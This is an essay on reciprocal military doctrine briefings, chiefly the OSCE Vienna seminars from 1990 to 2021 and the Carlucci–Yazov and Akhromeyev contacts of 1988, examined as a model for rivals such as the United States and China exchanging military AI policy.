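# Reciprocal military doctrine briefings as a model for exchanging military AI policy between rivals

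## What military doctrine is and why rivals brief each other on it

In a doctrine briefing, officials or officers of one state explain their doctrine or military policy to those of another and take questions. The states of Europe, North America and the former Soviet Union have held such briefings in Vienna since 1990, under the body that in 1995 became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The United States has been a member from the start, but China does not belong. Both countries are now bringing artificial intelligence into their armed forces, and both have stated positions on the role people must keep in decisions to use force. The argument for explaining these rules to each other is that each government otherwise has to guess, and guesses about a rival tend toward the worst. The objection is that a government can describe its rules however it likes without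 penalty, which signaling theorists call cheap talk. The strength of this objection depends partly on what a state reveals when it explains its doctrine and what it can withhold.

### Doctrine, posture and war plans

Military doctrine is a state's official account of what its armed forces are for and how it means them to fight. Müller (2001), in *Multinational Security Cooperation and Military Doctrines in the OSCE Area*, places doctrine where politics and the military meet. Political leaders set objectives, and doctrine lays down when, why, by what means and in what organization the forces will deploy in peacetime and fight in war. Doctrine differs from posture, which is the size, equipment, location and readiness of the forces. Satellites can photograph much of a state's posture, but outsiders learn about its doctrine mainly from texts, training and what officers say. War plans are narrower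 than doctrine because they assign specific units to specific ground or targets in a given contingency. Governments keep war plans secret, but they can discuss doctrine at length without disclosing them.

Outsiders often learn most when doctrine and posture disagree, because the mismatch reveals something they could not have learned from posture alone. If a state claims a purely defensive doctrine while its forces are ready to attack, Müller argues, its neighbors will conclude that it is trying to deceive them and will adjust their own defenses. An aggressive doctrine without the troops, training or deployments to carry it out points to a bluff, usually made partly out of fear, and Müller recommends responding with patient, discreet diplomacy.

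The word "doctrine" has caused confusion between rivals. Kipp (1990), in *Western Threat Perception and the Military Doctrine of the Warsaw Treaty Organization*, a study for the US Army, compared the two Cold War usages. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff used the term for the basic principles that guide forces in action. Soviet writers used it much more broadly, for a state's accepted views on the aims and character of a possible war, on preparing its armed forces for it, and on the means of waging it. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, announced that its doctrine was "strictly defensive" and proposed talks with NATO on the subject. Some Western analysts read the announcement as a statement about defense policy and posture, others read it as one about methods of fighting, and others dismissed it as propaganda. Kipp cites a proposal by the analyst Peer Lange to drop the Soviet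 categories and have the two alliances discuss their threat assessments, because these reveal political as well as military reasoning.

Soviet theory split doctrine into a political side and a military-technical side. On the political side, the Communist Party defined the threat, judged how likely war was and what kind it would be, and decided how much of the burden society should carry. The military-technical side covered how the forces would prepare and fight. The armed forces had the main responsibility for it, although Party leaders made the final decisions. A Soviet spokesman could therefore describe the political side accurately and leave out the military-technical side.

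In *Another Look at the USSR's “Defensive” Doctrine* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1988), William Scott, a retired US Air Force colonel who had twice served as an attaché in Moscow, traced how this worked. A 1971 handbook for Soviet officers described the doctrine as offensive. In 1981 the Soviet Academy of Sciences changed "offensive" to "defensive" in a new edition of one of its books. Yet a 1986 textbook still stressed strategic offensive operations, and in the Soviet scheme strategy carries out doctrine. A 1987 book for officers resolved the contradiction by explaining that only the political side of the doctrine was defensive, and that the military-technical side required attack once war had begun. On this reasoning, even the invasions of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Afghanistan in 1979 had not been offensive. Kipp gives similar evidence from the mid-1970s, when lecturers at the Soviet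 General Staff academy taught that a major offensive would open with surprise air strikes on enemy airfields, aimed first at nuclear-armed aircraft.

In early 1988, Scott reasonably saw no sign of immediate change in Soviet forces, but the change came soon afterwards. Müller holds that real security cooperation in Europe had to wait until Soviet doctrine and posture had both visibly become less threatening. The 1987 declaration was therefore an early sign of real change, but NATO could not have known that from the declaration alone. A briefing on military AI could leave a rival similarly unsure about actual practice. An official might truthfully say that people remain responsible for every use of force, but omit how many seconds an operator has to reject a target that the software proposes.

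### The misreading that a briefing can correct

The political scientist Robert Jervis described the underlying problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Because no higher authority enforces agreements between states, each looks after its own safety, and many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The others then respond with steps of their own. Jervis called the result a spiral, and *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that it can lead even states with compatible basic goals into competition and war.

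For example, an army that gathers several divisions near a border to rehearse repelling an invasion looks, from the other side, much like an army about to invade. Both Cold War alliances regularly held large maneuvers. Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel, recalls in an OSCE article on the early confidence-building measures that governments worried an exercise might turn out to be the start of a surprise attack.

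Kipp lists several reasons why experienced officials misread such things, including the opponent's secrecy, ambiguous information, the difficulty of measuring military power, errors of reasoning, bureaucratic politics and ideological assumptions about the other side. Prudent planners who cannot settle the matter assume the worst. A briefing can reduce secrecy a little, and a good question may expose a false assumption. But a briefing does nothing about bureaucratic politics in the listener's own government, and it does little to make military power easier to measure.

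A deeper limit is that a briefing can correct a mistake about present policy without reducing uncertainty about future conduct. Jervis points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that even a government certain of its rival's peaceful intentions today cannot rule out that the rival will turn aggressive later, and it cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either.

Sometimes the suspicious reading is right, and openness can lower fear that is justified. In 1981 the Soviet Union staged large exercises near the Polish border to intimidate Poland's reformers, a case that Darilek's *East–West Confidence-Building* sets beside the more hopeful history of military openness. Darilek also records early critics' worry that a state might announce an exercise, and even invite observers, as a ruse before attacking.

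### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

A confidence- and security-building measure (CSBM) is an agreed step, such as announcing exercises in advance or exchanging data, that makes military activity more open and predictable. Unlike arms control treaties, CSBMs do not cap or cut forces. Some do restrict what forces may do, for instance how often a state may hold very large exercises, but governments found these the hardest to negotiate. Darilek notes that in Europe, officials eventually chose to reduce their armies rather than accept tight restrictions on using them.

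Europe's CSBMs began with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, signed by the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the forerunner of the OSCE. The signatories agreed to announce maneuvers of more than 25,000 troops 21 days ahead, but each host decided whether to invite observers. Relations soon worsened, and by Richter's count observers attended 47 of the 72 large maneuvers announced between 1975 and 1986. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) doubled the notice period to 42 days, lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and required states to invite observers to the larger exercises and to accept up to three inspections a year on their territory. In the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990), the participants added a yearly exchange of data on forces, planned weapon deployments and military budgets, and decided to repeat the seminar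 on military doctrine that they had held in Vienna that winter. They declared the Stockholm and Vienna measures "politically binding", meaning that governments undertake to carry them out and may criticize one another for failing to, but no court can enforce them.

Schachter (1977), in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements*, explains that a state that breaks a nonbinding commitment owes no reparation. The commitment still acts as an instruction to the state's own officials, and it entitles the other parties to complain, so the state can no longer reply that the matter is purely its own affair. One of Schachter's examples is a 1908 arrangement on immigration. Japan agreed to curb the emigration of laborers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass discriminatory laws to exclude them. The arrangement held until Congress passed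 such a law in 1924. The case shows that an unenforceable promise between governments can last for years, but that a legislature with other priorities can end it.

Governments have practical reasons to prefer this form. In *The Legal Significance of CSCE/OSCE Documents*, Fastenrath (1997) suspects that the Helsinki signatories wanted to avoid domestic legislative procedures that would have delayed the Final Act and might have blocked it. The Vienna Document also needed no lengthy ratification, which made it easier to adapt as Europe changed. According to *A new start for the Vienna Document*, a 2010 OSCE article, the participating states modified it three times between 1990 and 1999. They modified it again in 2011, and it now covers 57 states.

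For two rivals considering talks on AI, a political commitment is attractive mainly because it gives each the right to question the other. Darilek counts this right, and the expectation of an answer, among the lasting gains of the European measures. He adds that exchanging information by mutual agreement may matter more than the details exchanged, many of which the other side's intelligence services would have found out anyway. That last point applies only partly to AI, because intelligence services could watch an army move toward a border but would see far less of a rule about who must approve a target.

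### Policy briefings and technical data

New military technology is especially easy to misread. Müller observed that democracies sought the precision weapons and networks of the 1990s in order to win quickly and spare lives, if possible even the enemy's, but that the same technology also enabled highly effective offensive operations. A neighbor can see the capability but has to infer the motive. The same is true of military AI, and three kinds of policy could help a rival infer the motive. A state's principles for military AI are the general standards it professes, such as lawfulness or accountability. Its human-control policy specifies which military decisions a person must make or supervise when AI is in use. Its approval process consists of the reviews and signatures a system needs before the armed forces may develop or field it. In Soviet terms, principles belong to the political side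 of doctrine, while human-control policies and approval processes are closer to the military-technical side. A rival has more to learn from a briefing on the military-technical side, but the state giving it also has more reason to be vague.

A state can brief a rival on all three without sharing technical data, meaning the models themselves, their training data, test results, or the performance of the sensors that feed them. The policy covers what people in the armed forces may do with a system and who answers for it. Technical data show how the system works and where it fails, which a rival could use to copy or defeat it. The line between them can blur in practice. For example, an official who explains that a system must pass a certain test before approval is describing policy, but starts to share technical data by adding the score the system received.

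The CSCE states made a similar distinction in 1990. At the doctrine seminar, they discussed how their ideas about war related to the structure and activities of their forces. For the data exchange, they used an agreed format to list every formation down to the brigade or regiment, with its headquarters location, authorized strength and numbers of tanks, helicopters and artillery pieces. Teams of two could then visit a unit for up to twelve hours to check the figures, although the host did not have to show them sensitive equipment. The participants set up no such visits for doctrine, and counting a state's tanks would not show whether it intended to use them only in defense.

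Jervis argued in 1978 that states cooperate more readily when they lose little if the other side exploits them. This suggests why rivals might still begin with policy. A government that explains its approval process frankly and gets evasions in return loses a little time and perhaps some bargaining advantage, whereas it might lose the use of a weapon if it disclosed its test failures.

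## The Vienna doctrine seminars, 1990 to 2021

### From two alliances to 35 states

In May 1987, the Warsaw Pact proposed that "authoritative" spokesmen for the two alliances meet to discuss doctrine. Scott noted in Air & Space Forces Magazine that the offer raised Western hopes for arms control, but he wanted to see Soviet doctrine change before defense planners acted on those hopes. NATO and the Pact never held the meeting in that form. The idea resurfaced in March 1989, when the CSCE states opened a new round of talks on CSBMs in Vienna. According to *Redefined Soviet military doctrine in perspective*, those talks began with suggestions for exchanges of views on military policy. By then, the Stockholm agreement and a US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had made Soviet forces easier to observe, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had announced unilateral troop cuts.

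At a meeting of the two alliances, the Soviet Union would probably have spoken for the whole Pact. In the CSCE, each of the 35 states had its own delegation, including neutral countries such as Austria and Switzerland. Two Czechoslovak reserve colonels, Sládeček and Štěpánek (1992), write in *Vojenská strategie* that no member of the Pact ever proclaimed its own strategy or doctrine, because all of them followed Moscow's lead. This is slightly overstated for the Pact's last years. On January 12, 1990, a Polish deputy defense minister told his country's Senate that a national committee had debated Poland's own defense doctrine the month before. His speech appears in JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990), a US government bulletin of translated foreign news. Still, the seminar gave the Soviet Union's allies an unusual chance to present their own military policies to NATO.

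### The first seminar, January and February 1990

The first seminar opened in Vienna on January 16, 1990, and lasted three weeks. The CSCE states chose as its subject military doctrine "in relation to the posture, structure and activities of conventional forces" in Europe. That wording required each delegation to explain both its principles and what they meant for the size of its army and the exercises it held. *Confidence- and Security-Building Measures in the New Europe* (Lachowski, 2004) adds that the mandate did not ask delegates to propose substantially new CSBMs. The states wanted a free and open exchange, and because nobody was negotiating, a general could answer a question without weakening a bargaining position.

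The White House described the subject of the 1990 seminar as national military policies, forces and budgets (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). President Bush asked General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to give the first American presentation. The Soviet Union sent General Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of its General Staff, and many other countries sent officers of similar rank. They spoke about general doctrine during the first days, and other officers then covered force structure, training and budgets.

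Sládeček and Štěpánek print long extracts from the Western speeches in Czech translation. Powell began by saying that the United States could have retreated into isolation after 1945, as it had after the First World War, but chose a worldwide role because it had suffered too often from underestimating threats. He said it had organized its forces to deter aggression and would use force if necessary to defend its citizens, allies and interests. He added that the United States could not expect its allies to entrust their security to declarations, and so asked them to maintain capable forces of their own.

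Powell also explained NATO's plan to strike the successive waves of an attacking army, a plan that could easily look offensive from Moscow. He said NATO had too few forces to wait at the border and hold off one fresh armored wave after another. This explanation could be tested, because it implied that NATO should have less need for such strikes if Soviet tank numbers fell. Powell's other assurances were harder to test. He argued that an aggressive plan could never get past the scrutiny of 16 democratic societies, and that American troops would stay in Europe only as long as governments and the public there welcomed them.

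His allies also dwelt on the Pact's numbers. Admiral Dieter Wellershoff, West Germany's top officer, called the Pact's unilateral cuts commendable. But he said the Pact could still launch a surprise attack and a large-scale offensive because of its geographical advantage and its superiority in conventional, nuclear and chemical weapons. He called this the central problem of West German security. General Richard Vincent of Britain said that no nation could base its security on endangering others, and that the Pact still had far more forces than it could need for defense. Britain gave several presentations, according to Hansard (1990), the official record of the British Parliament.

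General Maurice Schmitt, the French chief of staff, explained that France, by contrast, aimed to deter a stronger enemy rather than match it, because France was a medium-sized power. It sought to convince the enemy that the nuclear damage it would suffer on its own territory would outweigh anything it could gain by defeating France. French conventional forces existed to handle small threats and to stop an enemy from getting around the nuclear deterrent. Nuclear forces lay outside the seminar's mandate, but Schmitt could hardly have explained French doctrine without discussing them.

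The Soviet Union's allies used the seminar to distance themselves from Moscow. General Anton Slimák, the Czechoslovak chief of staff, said on January 17 that his country would honor its obligations to the Pact, but demanded that these be based on equality and noninterference. Two days later his Hungarian counterpart, General László Borsits, said that Hungary wanted a Europe without blocs in the long term and a more democratic Pact in the meantime. He also mentioned Hungary's proposal for 50-kilometer-wide security zones along the borders with Austria and Yugoslavia. Both men still described their countries as members of the Pact, but a NATO officer in the audience could no longer assume that the Pact would fight as one. NATO learned at least as much from these differences as from the generals' statements about defensive doctrine.

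East German generals disclosed details that outsiders had rarely heard from them. A later issue of JPRS's *Arms Control* (1990) carries the East German news agency's report of a January 25 talk by Major General Hans-Werner Deim, which included previously unpublished facts about the army. Its two ground armies had orders to hold border areas 120 to 150 kilometers wide against an enemy two to three times as strong. After a cut of 600, East Germany had 2,542 tanks, of which 806 belonged to units on alert. The army had also reduced the share of personnel required to be available at all times from 80 to 50 percent. On January 31 another general, Rolf Lehmann, announced a further sharp cut in exercises. For 1990 the armed forces planned only one tactical exercise each for an army division, an air force division and a naval flotilla.

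Adding the 600 tanks back to Deim's figure gives 3,142, close to the 3,140 that Sládeček and Štěpánek list for East Germany from Soviet data. Both numbers came from the Pact's side, so the match does not prove them accurate. The news agency also reported that 5,800 Soviet tanks were stationed in East Germany, more than twice as many as the country's own, and an East German general could not promise how Moscow would use the Soviet tanks.

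East Germany was still rewriting its military doctrine when Deim and Lehmann briefed their rivals on it. On February 7, two days after the seminar closed, a council of parties and civic groups was still debating its text with the defense minister. The council renamed it "military policy guidelines", left several questions open, and agreed to submit the results to the parliament that voters would elect in March.

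Moiseyev, the Soviet chief of staff, also promised change. Hansard's *Soviet Union* entry records that about a month after the seminar, the British defense minister Archie Hamilton told Parliament that Moiseyev had described the General Staff's main task as making the armed forces unequivocally defensive. Hamilton added that the Soviet leadership was still debating the exact wording of a new doctrine. This was a sensible way to treat a rival's briefing, because he reported the claim without presenting the decision as settled.

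Officers also met in smaller groups between sessions. The Hungarian commanders met Powell and the heads of several other Western and neutral armies, who asked how Hungary was putting its defensive orientation into practice. On January 17 the top officers of the two German armies held what the East German press called the first German-German military summit. Günther Bühring, the head of the East German delegation, said in a radio interview that the Western participants had been astonished by the Pact countries' openness about their forces and budgets, and he praised his own generals' answers to questions. He had an interest in describing the seminar favorably, but others also left satisfied. According to Hansard, Hamilton called it an important and useful opportunity to explore the thinking of other nations. The head of the Czechoslovak delegation described the discussions as businesslike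 and open, but thought it would take time to judge their outcome.

The Vienna seminar did not quickly change the American military's plans. Two days after it opened, Powell said in West Germany that political change in the East gave him no reason to reduce or cancel large exercises in Europe (Tarrant, 1990, *Powell sees no reason to cut, cancel exercises*). The Soviet army began an exercise of up to 15,900 troops in East Germany on the day the seminar closed.

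### Budgets and implementation meetings

According to Lachowski, the seminar's two practical results were an exchange of information on military budgets and an agreement to hold annual meetings on how states were carrying out their CSBMs. Both went into the Vienna Document later that year. Each state agreed to send the others its military budget within two months of approving it, itemized under categories that the United Nations had adopted in 1980. The others then had two months to ask for clarification, and the CSCE text commits the sender to "make every effort" to answer fully and promptly. The states thus turned one of the seminar's topics into a yearly procedure with a similar format, in which a statement was followed by questions.

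Participation improved slowly. By Lachowski's count, 22 states supplied no information in 1994 on defense planning, the broader heading that by then included budgets. The number fell to 16 in 1997 and seven in 2002. Delegates also considered the discussions of defense planning at the annual meetings too brief and formal. In the late 1990s some of them proposed a regular dialogue on defense policy and strategy instead, which was close to what the seminars already offered.

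### The second seminar, October 1991

The CSCE states had planned a second seminar for the spring of 1991 but held it from October 8 to 18. By then a US-led coalition had fought the Gulf War, the Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and NATO had begun to rethink its purpose. Several governments therefore had no settled doctrine to present. Lachowski writes that participants looked for trends and directions instead of definite answers. They no longer discussed budgets, which they had moved to the annual implementation meetings.

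The delegations agreed that offensive doctrines and postures were no longer desirable or effective. They wanted arms control to continue and accepted openness as a normal part of military affairs. They also found that they had the same practical problems, such as shrinking budgets, closing bases and arms factories that needed civilian work. They made less progress on the hardest question, which was how to define a defensive activity and reorganize an army around it. Without agreement on what the word "defensive" excluded, each government could apply it to its own forces.

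Every delegation except the Soviet one recognized NATO's relevance to European security. Only two years earlier, the Soviet Union could have expected its allies to support it on this. The seminar could not resolve the disagreement, which continued after the Soviet Union dissolved and returned at later seminars as a dispute over NATO's enlargement.

Before the seminar met, the Soviet Union also proposed a separate seminar on naval doctrine, and the United States refused. American naval doctrine was plainly relevant, since Powell had compared his country to an island between two oceans in 1990 and explained why it depended on its navy. But the United States was strong at sea and had less to gain from an exchange on the subject. Governments can keep an exchange agreeable by leaving out the forces that worry the other side most.

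Delegates also found that they used the same words in incompatible ways, including "doctrine" itself. Sládeček and Štěpánek explain in a note on Vincent's speech that in Britain strategy came first and doctrine followed to support it, the reverse of the Soviet order. A Soviet officer who asked about British doctrine might therefore have received an answer about something less fundamental than he had in mind, without either side noticing. Delegates proposed that the CSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, an office in Vienna that served the CSBM system, draw up a comparative list of terms and concepts. They also suggested basing a code of conduct on the elements their doctrines shared, and holding smaller seminars on single topics.

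The participants acted on the last proposal within months. Czechoslovakia sponsored a seminar in Bratislava in February 1992 on converting military industry to civilian production, and Poland and Hungary sponsored another in Vienna in March on armies in democratic societies. The Conflict Prevention Centre convened both and invited NATO to send representatives, which the CSCE had never done before. The CSCE states also adopted a Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security in 1994, although the 1991 suggestion was at most one of its origins. It is unclear whether the Centre ever compiled the list of terms, and participants in the fourth seminar, ten years after the proposal, were still discussing the difference between a threat and a risk.

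### Five more seminars, 1998 to 2016

More than six years passed before the third seminar. By then the CSCE had become the OSCE, and the breakup of the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia had added many new members. The later meetings were much shorter than the first two.

| Year | Dates | Attendance | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | January 16 to February 5 | 35 states, with many chiefs of staff | Doctrine, force structure, training, budgets |
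| 1991 | October 8 to 18 | CSCE delegations | Doctrines in transition, restructuring of forces |
| 1998 | January 26 to 28 | About 350 people from 54 states, over 30 chiefs of staff | Security environment, international aspects of doctrine, military reform |
| 2001 | June 11 to 13 | Senior defense officials, officers, experts and academics | New risks, military reform, multilateral security |
| 2006 | Opened February 14 | About 300 officials and officers, 55 states | Strategy, technology, counterterrorism, openness about exercises |
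| 2011 | May 24 and 25 | OSCE delegations | Military doctrine |
| 2016 | February 16 and 17 | OSCE delegations | Military doctrine |
| 2021 | High-level seminar | No high-level Russian delegation | Rising tensions, transparency, disruptive technology |

In January 1998, relations between Russia and the West were still fairly good. An OSCE press release lists the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia and the NATO-Russia Founding Act among the signs of growing military cooperation, and one delegation spoke of "an era of partnership". Seminar participants agreed that the danger of a large war had receded and that regional conflicts and civil wars were now the main concern. Armies would have to focus less on defending territory and more on managing crises abroad. General Henry Shelton, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, was more cautious and listed lingering Cold War mistrust among the remaining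 challenges.

Some of the seminar's predictions turned out badly. Citing a paper circulated by the Italian delegation, Lachowski attributes to the seminar the view that threats would no longer create lasting alliances and that states would form temporary coalitions instead. A little over a year later, in March 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Russia's strong objections. Nothing suggests that the officers in Vienna had described their doctrines insincerely. Their governments disagreed about the crisis, and a common account of future military tasks did not help them settle it.

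The participants wanted to repeat the seminars every three or four years, and the 1999 version of the Vienna Document encouraged states to hold them periodically. The fourth seminar, in June 2001, kept to this schedule. Its participants again considered a global war unlikely and local conflicts more probable, and most saw a need for smaller and more mobile forces. The chairman recommended that states also present their doctrines at plenary meetings of the Forum for Security Co-operation, the OSCE body for military matters. This would have made doctrine briefings routine instead of limiting them to occasional large seminars. But the chairman's conclusions were not binding, and Lachowski notes that the attacks of September 11 soon overtook them.

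Delegates in 2001 had proposed a fifth seminar for 2004, but it took place in 2006, at Russia's request. According to AFP's *Discord At East West Military Doctrine Seminar* (2006), the states disagreed from the start over strategy, technology and counterterrorism. Russia criticized NATO's expansion into former Soviet republics and complained that the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the 1990 agreement that limited tanks, artillery and aircraft, had lost all its value.

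At the end of 2007, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. Its complaint in Vienna had accurately indicated its policy, and other governments had almost two years to act on it. Russia had explained its position clearly to an audience of senior officers, and the other states understood the objection. The dispute remained unresolved because they were unwilling to give Russia what it wanted.

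The seminars then took place every five years. For the 2011 seminar, the Forum set the dates in one decision and approved the agenda and timetable in another (OSCE, 2011). It did the same for the 2016 seminar, taking both decisions in 2015 (OSCE, 2016). The Forum decides by consensus, so Russia, Ukraine and the NATO countries all had to agree to the 2016 seminar a year after Russia annexed Crimea. Rivals can evidently keep a doctrine seminar going through a serious breakdown in relations, at least if it already exists and each sees some use in attending.

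### Russia's absence in 2021 and the invasion of Ukraine

Russia refused to send a high-level delegation to the eighth seminar in 2021. According to the OSCE, General Tod Wolters, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, urged states to be more transparent to avoid misunderstanding and misperception. General Robert Brieger, Austria's chief of defense staff, warned of rising tensions between states and the eruption of unresolved conflicts. Without senior Russian officers, the seminar lost its most important exchange. The participants could still explain their policies to one another, but most of them had little reason to fear one another.

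The Vienna Document also lets a state that is worried about unusual military activity ask the state responsible for an explanation, which is due within 48 hours. If the explanation doesn't resolve the concern, the worried state can call a meeting, first with the other state and then with all participating states. Unlike a doctrine seminar, this procedure concerns particular troops in a particular place.

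States had already found ways around the procedure for "unusual activities". In January 1991, between the first two seminars, some governments sought an emergency meeting to help prevent Soviet action against the Baltic republics. The Soviet delegation objected that the procedure covered only threats to security between states, and Moscow regarded this as an internal matter. During the Yugoslav crisis of 1991 and 1992, states invoked the procedure three times without success. Lachowski blames the lack of a clear definition of "unusual activities", the need for consensus, and the absence of any means to enforce peace.

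In February 2022, with Russian forces massed near its borders, Ukraine used the procedure to ask Russia for an explanation. Russia refused the consultations and invaded on February 24. Other governments learned something from the refusal that a polite explanation might have obscured, but they learned it very late. They could have read the low-level delegation of 2021 as an earlier warning, but it was ambiguous at the time. A government may stay away to protest, to avoid an unpleasant meeting, or to hide its plans, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

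The 2011 text remains the latest version of the Vienna Document. On the five-year rhythm, the ninth doctrine seminar would fall in 2026.

### Did the seminars change relations?

The first two seminars took place during the greatest improvement in East-West relations since 1945. They may have gone well only because relations had already improved, so it is hard to tell whether they contributed to that.

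The order of events supports this second reading. Almost three years passed between the Pact's offer and the first seminar, during which communist governments fell across Eastern Europe. On January 13, 1990, Hungary's prime minister announced that he and his Soviet counterpart had agreed Soviet troops no longer needed to stay in Hungary. Talks on their withdrawal from Czechoslovakia opened in Prague two days later, the day before the seminar began. Even the White House presented the seminar as a result of the changes in Eastern Europe, which in its view had made the CSCE a natural place for military leaders to talk.

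The same events made openness less risky. The two German states united in October 1990, and the East German army ceased to exist. Its tank numbers would have been valuable secrets in 1985, but keeping them secret protected very little by the time Deim read them out. The Czechoslovak and Hungarian generals gained from openness, because it helped them show that their new governments had broken with the old policies. Powell and Moiseyev represented states that expected to remain military powers, so their briefings are a better guide to what lasting rivals will disclose.

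There is also some evidence that the seminars themselves had effects. Sládeček and Štěpánek complain that the old political situation had forced deliberately distorted accounts of Western strategy on Czechoslovak readers. In 1992 they used the Vienna speeches to give a fairer account, so that officers could learn from it for their own country's defense. The speeches reached people who had not attended the seminars and corrected something they had been taught. But the colonels could publish such an article only because the political system had changed, and by then NATO was no longer an enemy.

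The two colonels also give reason to doubt that declarations alone could have achieved much under the old system. They recall a staff exercise in Prague in 1961 at which a Soviet general, Aleksei Antonov, asked what a commander should do if two sources reported that the enemy would launch a nuclear attack within 20 minutes. A Czechoslovak officer answered that he would strike first. Antonov replied that this made him the aggressor, since the Pact had promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The officer's answer followed from his training, and according to Sládeček and Štěpánek, the Pact's forces afterward practiced almost nothing but offensive operations.

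Specialists disagree about how much credit CSBMs in general deserve. In the preface to Lachowski's book, Alyson Bailes, then director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, credits them with helping to ensure that the Soviet Union and its alliance ended without military incident. Lachowski is more reserved. He thinks they may have been a catalyst for the CFE treaty, but that political change and the peaceful revolutions in the East brought it about. He says the 1991 seminar exposed the conservatism of military thinking and also helped former adversaries overcome stereotypes. Both can be true, since officers can come to trust one another personally well before they change how they plan.

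The later seminars often took place when relations were poor, and there is no sign that those of 2001, 2006, 2011 and 2016 slowed the decline in relations between Russia and the West. This suggests that regular briefings cannot improve relations by themselves. But the 2016 seminar shows that states can meet even when relations are bad. Better relations seem to have mainly affected what the meetings could produce. In 1990 the participants had three weeks and agreed on two lasting procedures, while in 2001 the chairman had three days and could offer only nonbinding recommendations.

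Nobody can say how 1990 would have gone without the seminar. All 35 states took part, so there are no non-participants to compare them with, and other talks could also have reassured the same governments. Negotiators were working on the CFE treaty in Vienna that winter, and a week after the seminar closed, foreign ministers met in Ottawa to discuss opening their airspace to observation flights. Intelligence assessments from before and after the seminar would be better evidence than the participants' praise, especially if an analyst had revised an estimate because of an answer given in Vienna. Hamilton's statement to Parliament is a small example of what such evidence might look like. It points to a modest effect, since the British government had listened with interest but still regarded Soviet doctrine as unsettled.

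The evidence suggests that once political leaders had begun to change course, the seminars helped officers on the other side learn what was changing in more detail than public speeches gave. When leaders were not changing course, as in 2006, officers could still learn what their rival objected to, but they could do little about it themselves.

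## Doctrine talks between two or a few rivals

American and Soviet military leaders began to question each other about doctrine two years before the first Vienna seminar, usually in meetings of a handful of people rather than 35 delegations. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states have since tried to explain their nuclear doctrines to one another, and the United States and China have held defense policy talks on and off since 1997. Small meetings give listeners more chances to press a vague speaker, but they also let either side easily punish the other by pulling out of the talks.

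### Carlucci and Yazov in Bern, March 1988

The contacts began in December 1987, when Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, was in Washington for a summit. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, invited him to the Pentagon. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Top Soviet Aide to See Pentagon Crisis Center*, no Soviet officer of his rank had ever been there. Three months later Carlucci met the Soviet defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, in Bern.

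Carlucci wanted to know whether the Soviet Union's much-publicized change of doctrine would lead to smaller forces, and what its new formula of "reasonable sufficiency" meant (The Harvard Crimson's *Carlucci, Soviets to Discuss Arms Policy*). At the opening dinner he told Yazov that they were not there to negotiate. He hoped to build "a background of understanding" for the arms control talks (the Los Angeles Times's *Carlucci Hails 1st Talks With Soviet Minister*).

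Stars and Stripes' *Carlucci still unclear on Soviet line* (1988) reports that Carlucci asked Yazov how the new defensive doctrine differed from the one the Soviet Union had professed under Leonid Brezhnev. Carlucci told reporters afterward that he still could not see the difference. When he asked several times about the Soviet lead in tanks and artillery, Yazov replied only that both sides had imbalances, since the United States had more helicopters and combat aircraft in Europe. Carlucci concluded that there were "no visible signs of change in doctrine". The Soviets had told him that such signs would take time, and he said the United States should watch for them and meanwhile carry on as before.

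At his press conference, Yazov said that sufficiency meant changing the pattern of military activities and the structure and deployment of forces, making cuts, and accepting strict verification. He gave no figures or dates, but the Americans now knew which changes to look for, and they could observe them because all of them concerned posture.

The two men made more progress on practical matters. American and Soviet warships had collided in the Black Sea the month before, and the ministers agreed that their forces should do more to avoid dangerous incidents. They also agreed to arrange visits between war colleges and to experiment with ways to identify nuclear weapons aboard ships. During the talks, a crisis broke out over a Nicaraguan attack on US-backed rebels. Carlucci raised it with Yazov, whose government supported Nicaragua, but they still finished their agenda.

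### Akhromeyev's visit and a private admission

Akhromeyev returned in July 1988 as Crowe's guest. According to the speeches and statements in *Selected Works of Admiral William J. Crowe, Jr., USN* (2013), the Americans let him board a new aircraft carrier, tour a missile silo and a bomber base, watch a field exercise, and ask questions of the service members he met. By his own account, he and Crowe talked for dozens of hours. They did not negotiate, because their political leaders had not instructed them to.

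*Akhromeyev Visit*, a confidential memo by Edward Rowny that the US government released in 2013, is a less polished record of the visit. Rowny, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, wrote down the questions and answers when Akhromeyev spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a private policy organization. When someone asked what Soviet forces were doing differently in their exercises, Akhromeyev said they were trying to use counteroffensives to give politicians 20 days to find a settlement. Asked whether these counterattacks would be purely conventional, he said the Soviet Union would use whatever force was necessary. Rowny called this "ominous". Akhromeyev avoided answering two other questions, about the civilian leadership's part in military decisions and the military's share of the economy.

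The answer about 20 days was useful because it suggested that Soviet planners still intended to go on the offensive if invaded. An army that plans a large counterattack needs many of the same tanks it would need to strike first, so NATO had reason to keep worrying about those tanks even if it accepted the new doctrine as sincere.

Rowny followed up in private with General Nikolai Chervov, an arms control specialist on the General Staff. Chervov said the problem was how "to play to a tie". Soviet forces had to counterattack without giving NATO an excuse to use nuclear weapons. He admitted that the Soviet Union had to work harder on its defensive doctrine and so far had "only vague ideas about it".

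This admission helps explain Yazov's answers in Bern. Carlucci had found them evasive, and perhaps they were, but Yazov may also have had no finished policy to describe. A listener who hears only generalities usually cannot tell evasion from an unfinished policy, and the two call for different responses. Rowny could tell the difference because a subordinate spoke frankly outside the formal program. His memo went to five officials, including Colin Powell, then the national security adviser, who gave the American presentation in Vienna 18 months later.

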